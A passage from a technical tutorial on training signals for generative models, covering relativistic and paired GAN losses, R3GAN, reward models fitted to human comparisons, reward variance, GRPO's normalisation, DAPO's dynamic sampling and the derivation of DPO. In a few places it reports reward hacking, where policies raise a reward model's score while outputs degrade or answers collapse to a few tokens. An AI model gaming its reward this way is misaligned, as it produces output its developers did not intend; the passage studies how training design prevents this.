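This score is linear in v. If the real velocity scores higher than the generated one at x, the slope of D there can't be zero, and moving the generated velocity along that slope raises its score. The critic's loss is the squared distance between the score and a target of +1 for real velocities or −1 for generated ones. The generator's loss has the same form but a target of +1, so its slope grows as the generated velocity's score falls further below +1.

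With this design, the discriminator could train for 16 steps per generator step. Ten epochs of adversarial training lowered an existing image model's FID from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more epochs of its ordinary training gave 8.64. This supports the tutorial's view that a strong discriminator is acceptable when its signal keeps a usable slope. But the generator was already good when adversarial training began, and adversarial training from scratch was slower than the ordinary method.

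One-step video models in 2026 also use a teacher, so that the generator does not depend on the discriminator alone. *One-Forcing* (Feng, Cui et al., 2026) combines the adversarial loss with guidance from a larger diffusion model and updates the critic five times for each generator update. Its model scored 83.76 on VBench. Training was more stable when the model generated one compressed frame at a time instead of three, perhaps because a score for the whole video is then easier to trace back to individual frames. *AAD-1* (2026) starts with the teacher's guidance and adds the discriminator later. Early one-step frames are far from real video, and each frame builds on errors in the previous ones, so the teacher brings the generator's output close enough to real video for adversarial training to be stable.

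## GANs that compare real and generated samples in pairs

Most of the discriminators described so far judge each image on its own. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) argues that this is a flaw in the standard GAN. A generator step raises D on generated images, but nothing in it lowers D on real ones. After a strong update, the discriminator may accept almost every image as real, even though half of each batch is generated. If all the images look equally real, each should get a probability of ½.

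The same paper compares this with minimising the JSD, which would lower D on real images from 1 to ½ while raising D on generated images from 0 to ½. In standard training, the generator's loss changes D only on generated images and pushes it past ½, towards 1.

The discriminator's gradient weights each real image by 1 − D, which is almost zero once the discriminator confidently classifies real images as real. The discriminator then learns almost entirely from generated images, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests that it stops learning what makes an image real.

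These objections apply to a discriminator that is not optimal. The optimal discriminator, p/(p + q), already accounts for the equal split, and its output on real images falls as generated images become common near them. But a discriminator that gets one update per generator step may be far from optimal.

### The relativistic loss

Let x be a real image and y a generated one, with scores s(x) and s(y). A relativistic discriminator estimates the probability that x is more realistic than y by applying the sigmoid to the margin. Since x is always the right answer, its cross-entropy, averaged over random pairs, is

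discriminator loss = −log σ(s(x) − s(y))

Showing the pair in the opposite order would add nothing, because σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m). The generator's loss swaps the labels, as the non-saturating loss does:

generator loss = −log σ(s(y) − s(x))

The discriminator's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(margin), with the real image as the preferred one. In preference data a person picks the winner, but here the real image wins by definition, even when the generated one looks better. Similarly, the teacher's answer always wins in Ye and colleagues' method for text.

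Pairing barely changes the optimal score. Suppose a pair contains images a and b in random order. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is the real one is

p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + q(a)p(b))

If a and b are one real and one generated sample in random order, the probability that a is the real one is σ(s(a) − s(b)). Here s = log p − log q + c, where p and q are the densities of real and generated samples and c is any constant. This probability minimises the expected cross-entropy, so the optimal score is the standard GAN's plus an arbitrary constant. Because the loss doesn't determine that constant, the scores can drift in practice, and Lin and colleagues add a small penalty to their adversarial flow models to keep them centred.

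### Real samples in the generator's gradient

The slope of the generator's loss with respect to s(y) is −σ(s(x) − s(y)). The chain rule then gives

gradient = −mean of [σ(s(x) − s(y)) × slope of s at y × slope of y with respect to the generator's weights]

Under the ordinary non-saturating loss, the first factor in the generator's gradient is the weight σ(0 − s(y)), where s(y) is the generated image's score. Pairing replaces the 0 with the score of a real image. A generated image that scores 4 has a weight of only 0.018 under the ordinary loss, whatever real images score. When it is paired with a real image that scores 6, its weight is 0.88, so the generator still gets a strong training signal from it.

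The generator gets no gradient through the real image's score, s(x), because it can't change a real image. The real image affects the size of the gradient for a generated image y, but the direction comes from the slope of the score at y. For a given discriminator, each sample's gradient therefore points the same way as under the ordinary loss. If the score is flat around y, the gradient vanishes even with pairing.

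The swapped labels, rather than the pairing, prevent loss saturation. In a paired minimax game, the generator would maximise the discriminator's loss, and the weight would be σ(s(y) − s(x)). For the two Gaussians four units apart, the optimal scores at the centres of the generated and real data are −8 and 8. The weight for that pair is about 0.0000001, compared with 0.0003 for the unpaired minimax loss. With swapped labels, it is almost 1.

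Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that a WGAN critic already compares real and generated samples, since its loss is minus the mean margin between their scores. But that loss has a constant slope in the margin, so real scores don't enter the WGAN generator's gradient. The success of WGANs is therefore weak evidence that real scores need to enter a generator's gradient.

### The averaged variant and the cat experiments

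A single random partner makes for a noisy comparison. The averaged variant compares each image with the mean score of the opposite kind:

- real image: D(x) = σ(s(x) − mean score of generated images)
- generated image: D(y) = σ(s(y) − mean score of real images)

The discriminator minimises the usual cross-entropy with these probabilities, and the generator minimises it with the labels swapped. If a real image scores 8 and generated images average 7, the standard GAN gives the real image a probability of nearly 1, while the averaged variant gives it 0.73.

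Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the losses on cat photographs, which were known to be difficult for standard GANs. The table gives the range of FID scores between 20,000 and 100,000 generator steps.

| Image size | Number of images | Standard GAN | Averaged relativistic GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 9,304 | 16.6 to 310.6 | 15.4 to 33.1 |
| 128 × 128 | 6,645 | stuck within a few steps | 21.1 to 39.7 |
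| 256 × 256 | 2,011 | stuck within a few steps | 32.1 to 102.8 |

Results for the strictly paired loss are given only at the smallest image size, where its FID ranged from 19.0 to 42.1. It was steadier than the standard loss, but its best FID was worse. At the largest size, spectral normalisation also made the standard GAN work, with a best FID of 54.1. WGAN-GP reached only 155.5, but it used one critic update per generator step instead of its usual five.

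Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. With one discriminator update per generator step, FID was 40.6 for the standard loss, 36.6 for the paired loss and 32.0 for the averaged one. With five updates and a lower learning rate, the paired loss did worse than the standard one (55.3 against 41.3). Adding WGAN-GP's penalty to the paired loss gave the best result, 25.6, but adding it to the averaged loss gave 331.9. Every run used the same random seed, so small differences mean little.

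In *On Relativistic f-Divergences*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2019) found that comparing every real image in a batch with every generated one did not improve on random pairs, although it should give a less noisy estimate. On cat images, the best FID worsened from 12.9 to 18.2. Jolicoeur-Martineau also proves that the paired loss defines a true divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match, but writes that why the averaged variant works better "remains a mystery".

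### Why pairing may keep more modes

*Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to compare samples in pairs. A standard discriminator can separate all real samples from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then move its samples just across it, near whichever real samples are closest. When samples are compared in pairs, each generated sample has to match the real sample it is paired with.

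Their smallest example has two real points and two generated ones. The table gives the value that the generator tries to lower, computed with the best possible discriminator.

| Generated points | Standard GAN | Paired GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Neither matches a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One matches, the other does not | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both sit on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| Each matches a different real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

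When two generated points sit on the same real point, one has to move away before it can reach the other real point. This move raises the standard loss from −0.48 to −0.35, which makes the collapsed state a trap, but the move does not raise the paired loss. Sun and colleagues prove that for n distinct real points, the standard loss has nⁿ − n! such traps, about ten billion when n is 10. The paired loss has none, because from any starting point there is a path to the solution along which the loss never rises. They caution that gradient descent may not find this path, parts of which can be flat.

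In a test with two clusters of data, the standard GAN's discriminator loss settled near 0.48, the value for a collapsed generator. The paired GAN escaped collapse in 800 steps, about three times as fast as the standard GAN. On CIFAR-10, pairing lowered FID from 49.1 to 33.8 without spectral normalisation, but only from 28.1 to 27.2 with it. On STL-10, another set of photographs, pairing without spectral normalisation made FID slightly worse, raising it from 50.4 to 52.5. Pairing also helped some small networks considerably. With a quarter of the usual channels, a residual network's FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.2 to 31.3.

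### R3GAN

Pairing alone doesn't make training converge. In the Dirac-GAN, the real data are all at 0, where the score ψx is always 0, so subtracting the real score changes nothing. Huang and colleagues use this to show that an unpenalised paired GAN circles the solution, as the standard GAN does. They also prove that the paired GAN, like the standard one, converges with either R1 or R2 if training starts close to the solution.

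Their model, R3GAN, combines the paired loss with both penalties. Their test on 1,000 kinds of image separates the contributions:

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds covered | KL divergence from equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | R1 | diverged | – |
| Paired | R1 | diverged | – |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

In this test, R2 prevented divergence and pairing prevented dropped modes. Both runs without R2 diverged as the discriminator's slope on generated images exploded, and varying the strength of R1 from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilise the paired run. The convergence theorem requires only one penalty, but it does not cover early training, when a powerful discriminator can satisfy R1 on real images and still have a very steep slope on generated ones.

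On photographs of faces, the loss mattered less than the network design. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 in a short training run. Removing its special features raised FID to 12.46, switching to the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modernising both networks lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made the new networks practical. That is plausible, but they did not report training the final networks with the old loss, and the stripped-down StyleGAN2 had already trained stably with R1 alone.

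The fully trained models compare well with StyleGAN2 and the diffusion models in the study. The last column shows the best of those diffusion models and how many network evaluations it needs per image. R3GAN and StyleGAN2 each need one evaluation per image.

| Dataset | R3GAN FID | StyleGAN2 FID | Best diffusion FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 (200) |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 3.32 | 2.39 (79) |
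| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42, with ADA | 2.48 (35) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | – | 2.23 (79) |

StyleGAN-XL, a later relative of StyleGAN2, had a lower (better) FID than R3GAN on three of these datasets, including 1.52 on ImageNet. But its discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, which can improve FID without making images look better to people. R3GAN's recall, a measure of variety, was 0.59 on ImageNet, slightly below the 0.63 of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

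### Use in 2025 and 2026

Later work uses R3GAN's combination of a paired loss and two penalties in larger models, often with penalties that take less compute. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) pairs real and generated images and approximates both penalties with small random perturbations. Lin and colleagues do the same, and found they could apply the penalties to only a quarter of each batch without losing quality. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to train a faster sampling procedure for diffusion models.

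*AgentGarten* (2026) computes the exact penalties with less computation. Its discriminator is a frozen pretrained network with a small trainable head. One backward pass finds the slope of the score with respect to the sample, and a forward pass propagates that slope through the frozen network. Computing the penalty's gradient then requires differentiating only the head, which avoids a second backward pass through the whole discriminator.

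Audio models use paired losses too. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) trains a one-step generator with a relativistic discriminator. *SAME* (2026), which compresses and reconstructs music, compares each recording with its own reconstruction instead of pairing them at random. This makes the comparison more specific, since the two differ only in the reconstruction's errors.

Not all GANs compare samples in pairs, and doing so doesn't always help. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) improved two image models with an unpaired hinge loss, in which the generator maximises the critic's score for its samples. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

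### Winning every pair

*RelA-Diffusion* (2026), which generates brain scans, links gradient saturation in ordinary GANs to their binary real-or-fake decisions and says that relativistic comparison gives a smoother signal. But comparisons are also binary, and a discriminator can get all of them right. In the two-point example, the paired value is 0 whenever neither generated point matches a real one, however close the generated points are to the real ones. The discriminator approaches that value by widening every margin without limit.

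The slope of the discriminator's loss shrinks as the margin grows, and Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that this effectively stops the growth at a margin of around 2 or 3. But the slope at 3 is still 0.047, so the margin keeps growing slowly. If it started at 0 and grew at a rate equal to the slope, it would take about 18 times as long to reach 6 as to reach 3. A least-squares version of the loss sets a target margin of exactly 1, but a discriminator that meets it still scores the real sample higher than the generated one in every pair.

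Pairing compares a generated sample's score with the score of a real sample instead of a fixed zero. Once the discriminator scores the real sample x far above the generated sample y in every pair, the generator's weights σ(s(x) − s(y)) are all close to 1, much as they are under the ordinary non-saturating loss. Whether the generator can learn then depends on the slope of the score around its samples, which R3GAN controls with its penalties.

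## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A paired GAN treats the real image as the winner of every comparison, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) people choose the winner, usually between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model trained on their choices usually stays frozen while the policy trains, so its scores can't adapt if they are flat or misleading on the policy's later answers.

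### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert describes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model until it can follow users' questions.
2. Collect people's choices between answers, and fit a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal state at the last token into a score. Most developers train it for a single pass over the comparisons, because more passes tend to overfit. In the third step, the policy maximises

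mean score − λ × KL(policy‖starting policy)

The KL term keeps the policy near its starting point, to limit reward hacking.

### The information in one label

Suppose the reward model predicts that answer A will beat answer B with probability p. The average information in the label, in bits, is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A second measure is how precisely the margin can be estimated from labels. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss changes with the margin at the rate p(1 − p), whichever answer wins. This rate is each label's weight in estimating the margin, so n independent labels on the same pair give a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

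| Predicted win rate | Margin | Bits per label | Weight p(1 − p) | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.0099 | 404 |

At a win rate of 0.99, most of the information comes from upsets, which happen once in 100 comparisons. An upset carries 6.6 bits, while the expected result carries 0.014 bits. The table assumes that the predictions are right. If the reward model is confidently wrong, upsets are common and each one produces a nearly full-size gradient.

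A ranking carries less information than its number of pairs suggests. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, people ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but a ranking of nine can carry at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. Lambert reports that shuffling these correlated pairs into the dataset makes the reward model overfit, so InstructGPT's developers kept each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged their losses.

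A label records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this margin from how often annotators disagree. If everyone prefers an answer to the same answer with a typo, the best-fitting margin is infinite, although the improvement is trivial. If half of the annotators love a joke and half hate it, its margin over a plain answer is zero. The margin therefore measures agreement, which may have little to do with how much better the answer is.

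The label also does not identify which part of the answer decided the comparison. If the winner is both longer and more accurate, the label is consistent with rewarding either length or accuracy. Only pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate can separate the two. Process reward models, which Lambert also describes, reduce this ambiguity by scoring each step of a chain of reasoning, but they need a label for every step.

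### Choosing which pairs to label

Comparing an excellent answer with gibberish wastes a label, since the result is almost certain. The entropy formula scores pairs highest when their predicted win rate is near 0.5, but a reward model can predict 0.5 for two reasons. Its training data may provide good evidence that the answers are equally good, or no evidence about them at all.

Training several reward models on different samples of the data helps to distinguish these cases. If two models both predict 0.5 for a pair, its label can't favour either model. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is again 0.5, but the pair is more useful to label because its label carries 0.53 bits about which model is right. That is the entropy of the average prediction, 1 bit, minus the average entropy of the two predictions, 0.47 bits.

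The pairs should also include answers that the policy is likely to generate. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy and how many from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, labelled every pair in place of human judges.

| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
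|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |

The reward model trained only on the dataset's pairs was the most accurate on the dataset's answers and the least accurate on the policy's, and its reward variance was half that of the model trained only on the policy's pairs. A mixture looks like a good compromise, since using dataset pairs for a quarter of the prompts raised accuracy on the dataset's answers by ten percentage points over the policy's pairs alone and barely changed accuracy on the policy's answers or reward variance. Real annotators would be less consistent than ArmoRM, especially on close pairs.

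### Why low reward variance slows the policy

When the mean score is the baseline, the policy gradient is the average of (score − mean score) × gradient of log π(answer). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the root-mean-square size of the gradient of log π. The policy gradient is therefore small when likely answers get nearly the same score, no matter how accurately the critic ranks them.

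A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it does not, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small. For a general language model, the time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. It is only a lower limit, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

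Suppose that a policy writes three answers with equal probability, and that two reward models rank them identically. Model A scores them 0, 1 and 2, while model B scores them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. Both have perfect accuracy, but the reward variance is 0.67 for A and 0.000067 for B. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the gradients are

- model A: −0.33, 0 and 0.33
- model B: −0.0033, 0 and 0.0033

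Without the KL term, and with very small steps, training on B moves the policy along the same path as training on A, but 100 times as slowly. With the KL term, the final policies also differ. At λ = 0.05, the policy trained on A ends up writing the best answer almost always, while the one trained on B writes it only 40% of the time.

Raising the learning rate and lowering λ would fix this example, since B's scores are A's divided by 100, plus a constant. But no single setting works if the scores are compressed on some prompts and well spread on others. Razin and colleagues add that multiplying every reward by a constant also multiplies the noise in the gradient estimate. When they tried this scaling in preliminary experiments, the trends did not change.

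For their theorem on accuracy, Razin and colleagues constructed two extreme reward models. The first ranks every answer correctly but scores them all nearly equally. The second gives one good answer a score of 1 and all others low scores, in an order that can be almost entirely wrong. The second model's accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible answers, which is practically zero for text. The policy still learns quickly from it if the policy already writes the good answer reasonably often. The proof covers only policies with a separate adjustable number for each answer and assumes exact gradients.

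### Testing reward models as teachers

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with each of the five reward models in the table. They used a policy gradient that does not divide by the standard deviation. They also made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This sixth model still ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but its reward variance was only 0.111.

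This perfectly accurate model raised the true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than less accurate models did, as expected given that half of its prompts gave almost no signal. During the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself, which had a reward variance of 0.256. But in longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models and sometimes fell.

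Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, partly because training with the perfectly accurate model raised true reward so slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the correlation fell to 0.41 for variance alone and was 0.89 for the average. The correlations were only 0.26 for variance and 0.29 for the average when the policy's initial fine-tuning used the reward models' own training data, which made the reward models' variances more similar.

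Four public reward models provided a more realistic test. RewardBench measures the accuracy of reward models. The other figures are for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Gain in training reward | Gain in true reward | Gain in true reward with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
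| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.544 | 0.705 | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.549 | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and its own score rose the most, but it was also the least accurate and gave the smallest true gain without GRPO. The best reward model to train with depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, despite its modest benchmark score, while GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama.

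### What dividing by the standard deviation does

In the three-answer example, GRPO solves the problem of low variance by dividing by the standard deviation. Models A and B both give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the policy learns equally fast from either. B's low variance then does no harm, provided the small differences in its scores reflect real differences in answer quality.

Suppose each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The error is negligible for model A, but for model B it reverses the order of neighbouring answers 24% of the time, and of the best and worst answers 8% of the time. The division gives these mistakes the same weight as A's correct rankings. Without the division, B's mistakes would have hardly any effect on a batch that also contained prompts with well-spread scores.

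Exact ties behave differently from near ties. Most implementations add a small constant, such as 0.000001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

| Scores | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 1.00000, 1.00001, 1.00002 | −0.00001, 0, 0.00001 | −1.09, 0, 1.09 |
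| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in reward. A critic that gives fine-grained scores then has the same effect as one that only picks the better answer.

Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt, so the size of the reward gap had no effect in their GRPO runs. On Pythia, GRPO lowered the true gain with all four public reward models. On the instruction-following Llama, where reward variance was lowest, it raised the true gain with all four, for example from 0.105 to 0.150 with GRM-Gemma-2-2B. This fits the idea that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps most when variance is low. But the division also changes the overall step size, so these runs don't isolate the effect.

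*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of amplified noise in image generation. Reward models often gave nearly equal scores to similar images from one prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores turned small differences into large advantages. As training continued, scores kept rising while images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another.

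To fix this, Wang and colleagues compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's win rate as its reward. This reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84 percentage points. However, win rates still do not show how much better one image is than another. If a judge ranks four images consistently and without ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. The gain probably arises because, as Wang and colleagues argue, comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each one separately.

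A more direct test is to remove the division and keep everything else the same. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, did this with a hand-written reward for school mathematics problems:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus up to 0.3 for length

When all five answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. The rewards might range from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and dividing by that standard deviation gives the shortest wrong answer an advantage of about 1.4. With ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from about 0.715 to an average of 0.080 within 40 steps, and its answers shrank to a few tokens. Without the division, accuracy ended at 0.718. On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 0 with ordinary GRPO and 0.675 without the division.

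Reducing the length penalty does not necessarily help. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that when an added term accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards within a failed group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the term's coefficient. Doubling or halving the coefficient changes the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. In Yu's tests, a maximum penalty of 0.1 still caused a collapse.

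Most of Yu's comparisons without the division are single runs, and a length penalty is a systematic bias, unlike the random error of a learned critic. The direction of the bias also mattered, since accuracy did not collapse when Yu rewarded the longest wrong answers instead. This is probably because padding leaves the answer intact, while extreme brevity removes it.

### DAPO's dynamic sampling

With right-or-wrong rewards, exact ties are common. If a policy attempts a problem 16 times and solves it with probability p each time, all 16 attempts get the same reward with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. This is nearly zero at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99. When all the rewards are the same, every attempt has zero advantage and contributes no policy gradient, so the signal shrinks as the policy improves. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40%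 to 69% during training of a 7-billion-parameter model.

*DAPO* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling to keep the batch full:

1. Sample a group of answers for each problem.
2. Discard every group in which all answers are correct or all are wrong.
3. Sample more problems until the batch is full.

Every group in the batch then has a usable gradient. Adding this step to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The step was the last of several changes, so its separate effect could differ in another setup. It requires more sampling, but the model reached the same accuracy in less training.

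Dynamic sampling does not create a signal for problems that lack one. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it discards the hardest and easiest problems, which biases training towards those of medium difficulty. The paper's method draws more answers for hard problems. If the policy solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 16 attempts and 72% with 128.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. It attributes this to filtering, which can remove the correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. This explanation doesn't fit DAPO's published rule, which discards whole groups.

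The rule also depends on recognising a tie. In Yu's experiment, filtering out groups with equal total rewards removed only about 2 of 32 groups per batch, because length made rewards differ even within groups where every answer was wrong. Accuracy ended at 0.040. Filtering on correctness alone removed 16 to 24 groups per batch, and accuracy ended at 0.754.

A learned reward model has the same difficulty because its scores are almost never exactly equal. A filter would need to treat a group as tied when the spread of its scores falls below some minimum, and choosing that minimum requires an estimate of the noise in the scores.

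### Recording the strength of a preference

Another approach is to collect more than an order from annotators. For Llama 2, Meta's developers added a required margin m to the Bradley–Terry loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(margin − m)

With a margin term of m = 3 in the loss, the slope at a score difference of 3 rises from 0.047 to 0.5, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Razin and colleagues suggest larger margins as one possible way to increase reward variance. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 after its benefit diminished at larger scale.

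Numerical ratings of strength are also hard to calibrate, because two people who agree on the better answer may give it different ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask for another comparison instead. An annotator who prefers A to B and C to D also chooses which of these two preferences is stronger. The loss for the stronger pair is

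−log σ(margin of stronger pair − margin of weaker pair)

Training treats the weaker pair's margin as a fixed number. Otherwise, it could lower the loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker preference.

A test of the idea used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model, and took the strength labels from UltraFeedback's numerical scores. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy on new pairs was about eight percentage points above the nearest baseline. When preferences were sampled at random, strong ones had more influence on training. This lowered accuracy, but the predicted margins tracked the true ones better and the policy wrote better answers. Balanced sampling had improved results on close pairs at the expense of clear ones. This is a reason not to collect labels only for close pairs, even though each of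 those labels carries the most information.

Disagreement between annotators is another source of detail. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, instead of on the majority's choice. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can record a split vote only as a smaller margin, so a contested pair looks the same as a pair of similar answers. If a group contains only answers separated by these small margins, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales the margins back to full size and removes the record of disagreement.

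A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict a win rate of 0.76, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

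Fang and colleagues proved that two coarse labels per answer fix this. One label records whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its quality must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.

On MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per comparison, the ordinary reward model scored 71.7% on RewardBench. Adding threshold labels from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 80.4% but lowered accuracy on a second benchmark from 59.3% to 58.2%. The Gaussian model without threshold labels performed much like the ordinary one, which supports the argument that comparisons alone aren't enough. But the labels also add another model's judgement of quality, which could explain part of the improvement.

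During reinforcement learning, the new reward models kept improving or maintaining the policy's quality, as measured by a separate reward model, while the plain Gaussian model and the one trained on majority votes soon led to reward hacking. The estimated uncertainty also helped when Fang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several answers. They selected better answers by ranking them on a cautious score, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

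## Direct Preference Optimization, where the policy is its own critic

In RLHF, the reward model and the policy are separate networks, so the policy can keep learning after the reward model's loss has flattened. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. In DPO, one network both generates the answers and scores them, so the policy stops learning when its loss as a critic flattens.

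### The reward inside the policy

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, with β as the weight of the KL term:

mean reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. For any reward r, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

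r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from another cancels it. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. With β = 0.1, an answer that is now twice as likely has an implicit reward of 0.069.

Let y_w be the preferred answer in a pair and y_l the rejected one. Putting their implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

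DPO loss = −log σ(z)

z = β × [log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

The policy now replaces the reward model in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent any Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt that changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

### The coefficient on each pair

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(−z) × [gradient of log π(y_w) − gradient of log π(y_l)]

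Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the coefficient σ(−z) sets how strongly. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so z is 0 and the coefficient is 0.5. With β = 0.1, a log-ratio difference of 50 (the bracket in the formula for z) gives z = 5 and a coefficient of about 0.007. This difference accumulates over tokens, so in a rejected answer of 200 tokens, a 22% fall in each token's probability is enough to produce it.

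The coefficient makes the margin z settle at a value set by how often annotators prefer y_w. Suppose they choose y_w with probability p. Labels for y_w pull z up with strength σ(−z), and labels for y_l pull it down with strength σ(z). These pulls balance when σ(z) = p. For p = 0.9, that gives z = 2.2, which is a log-ratio difference of 22 at β = 0.1. Without the coefficient, every pair would keep pulling at full strength, and log π(y_l) could fall without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that this unweighted version can cause the language model to degenerate.

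The trouble is that z records only the difference between the two answers.

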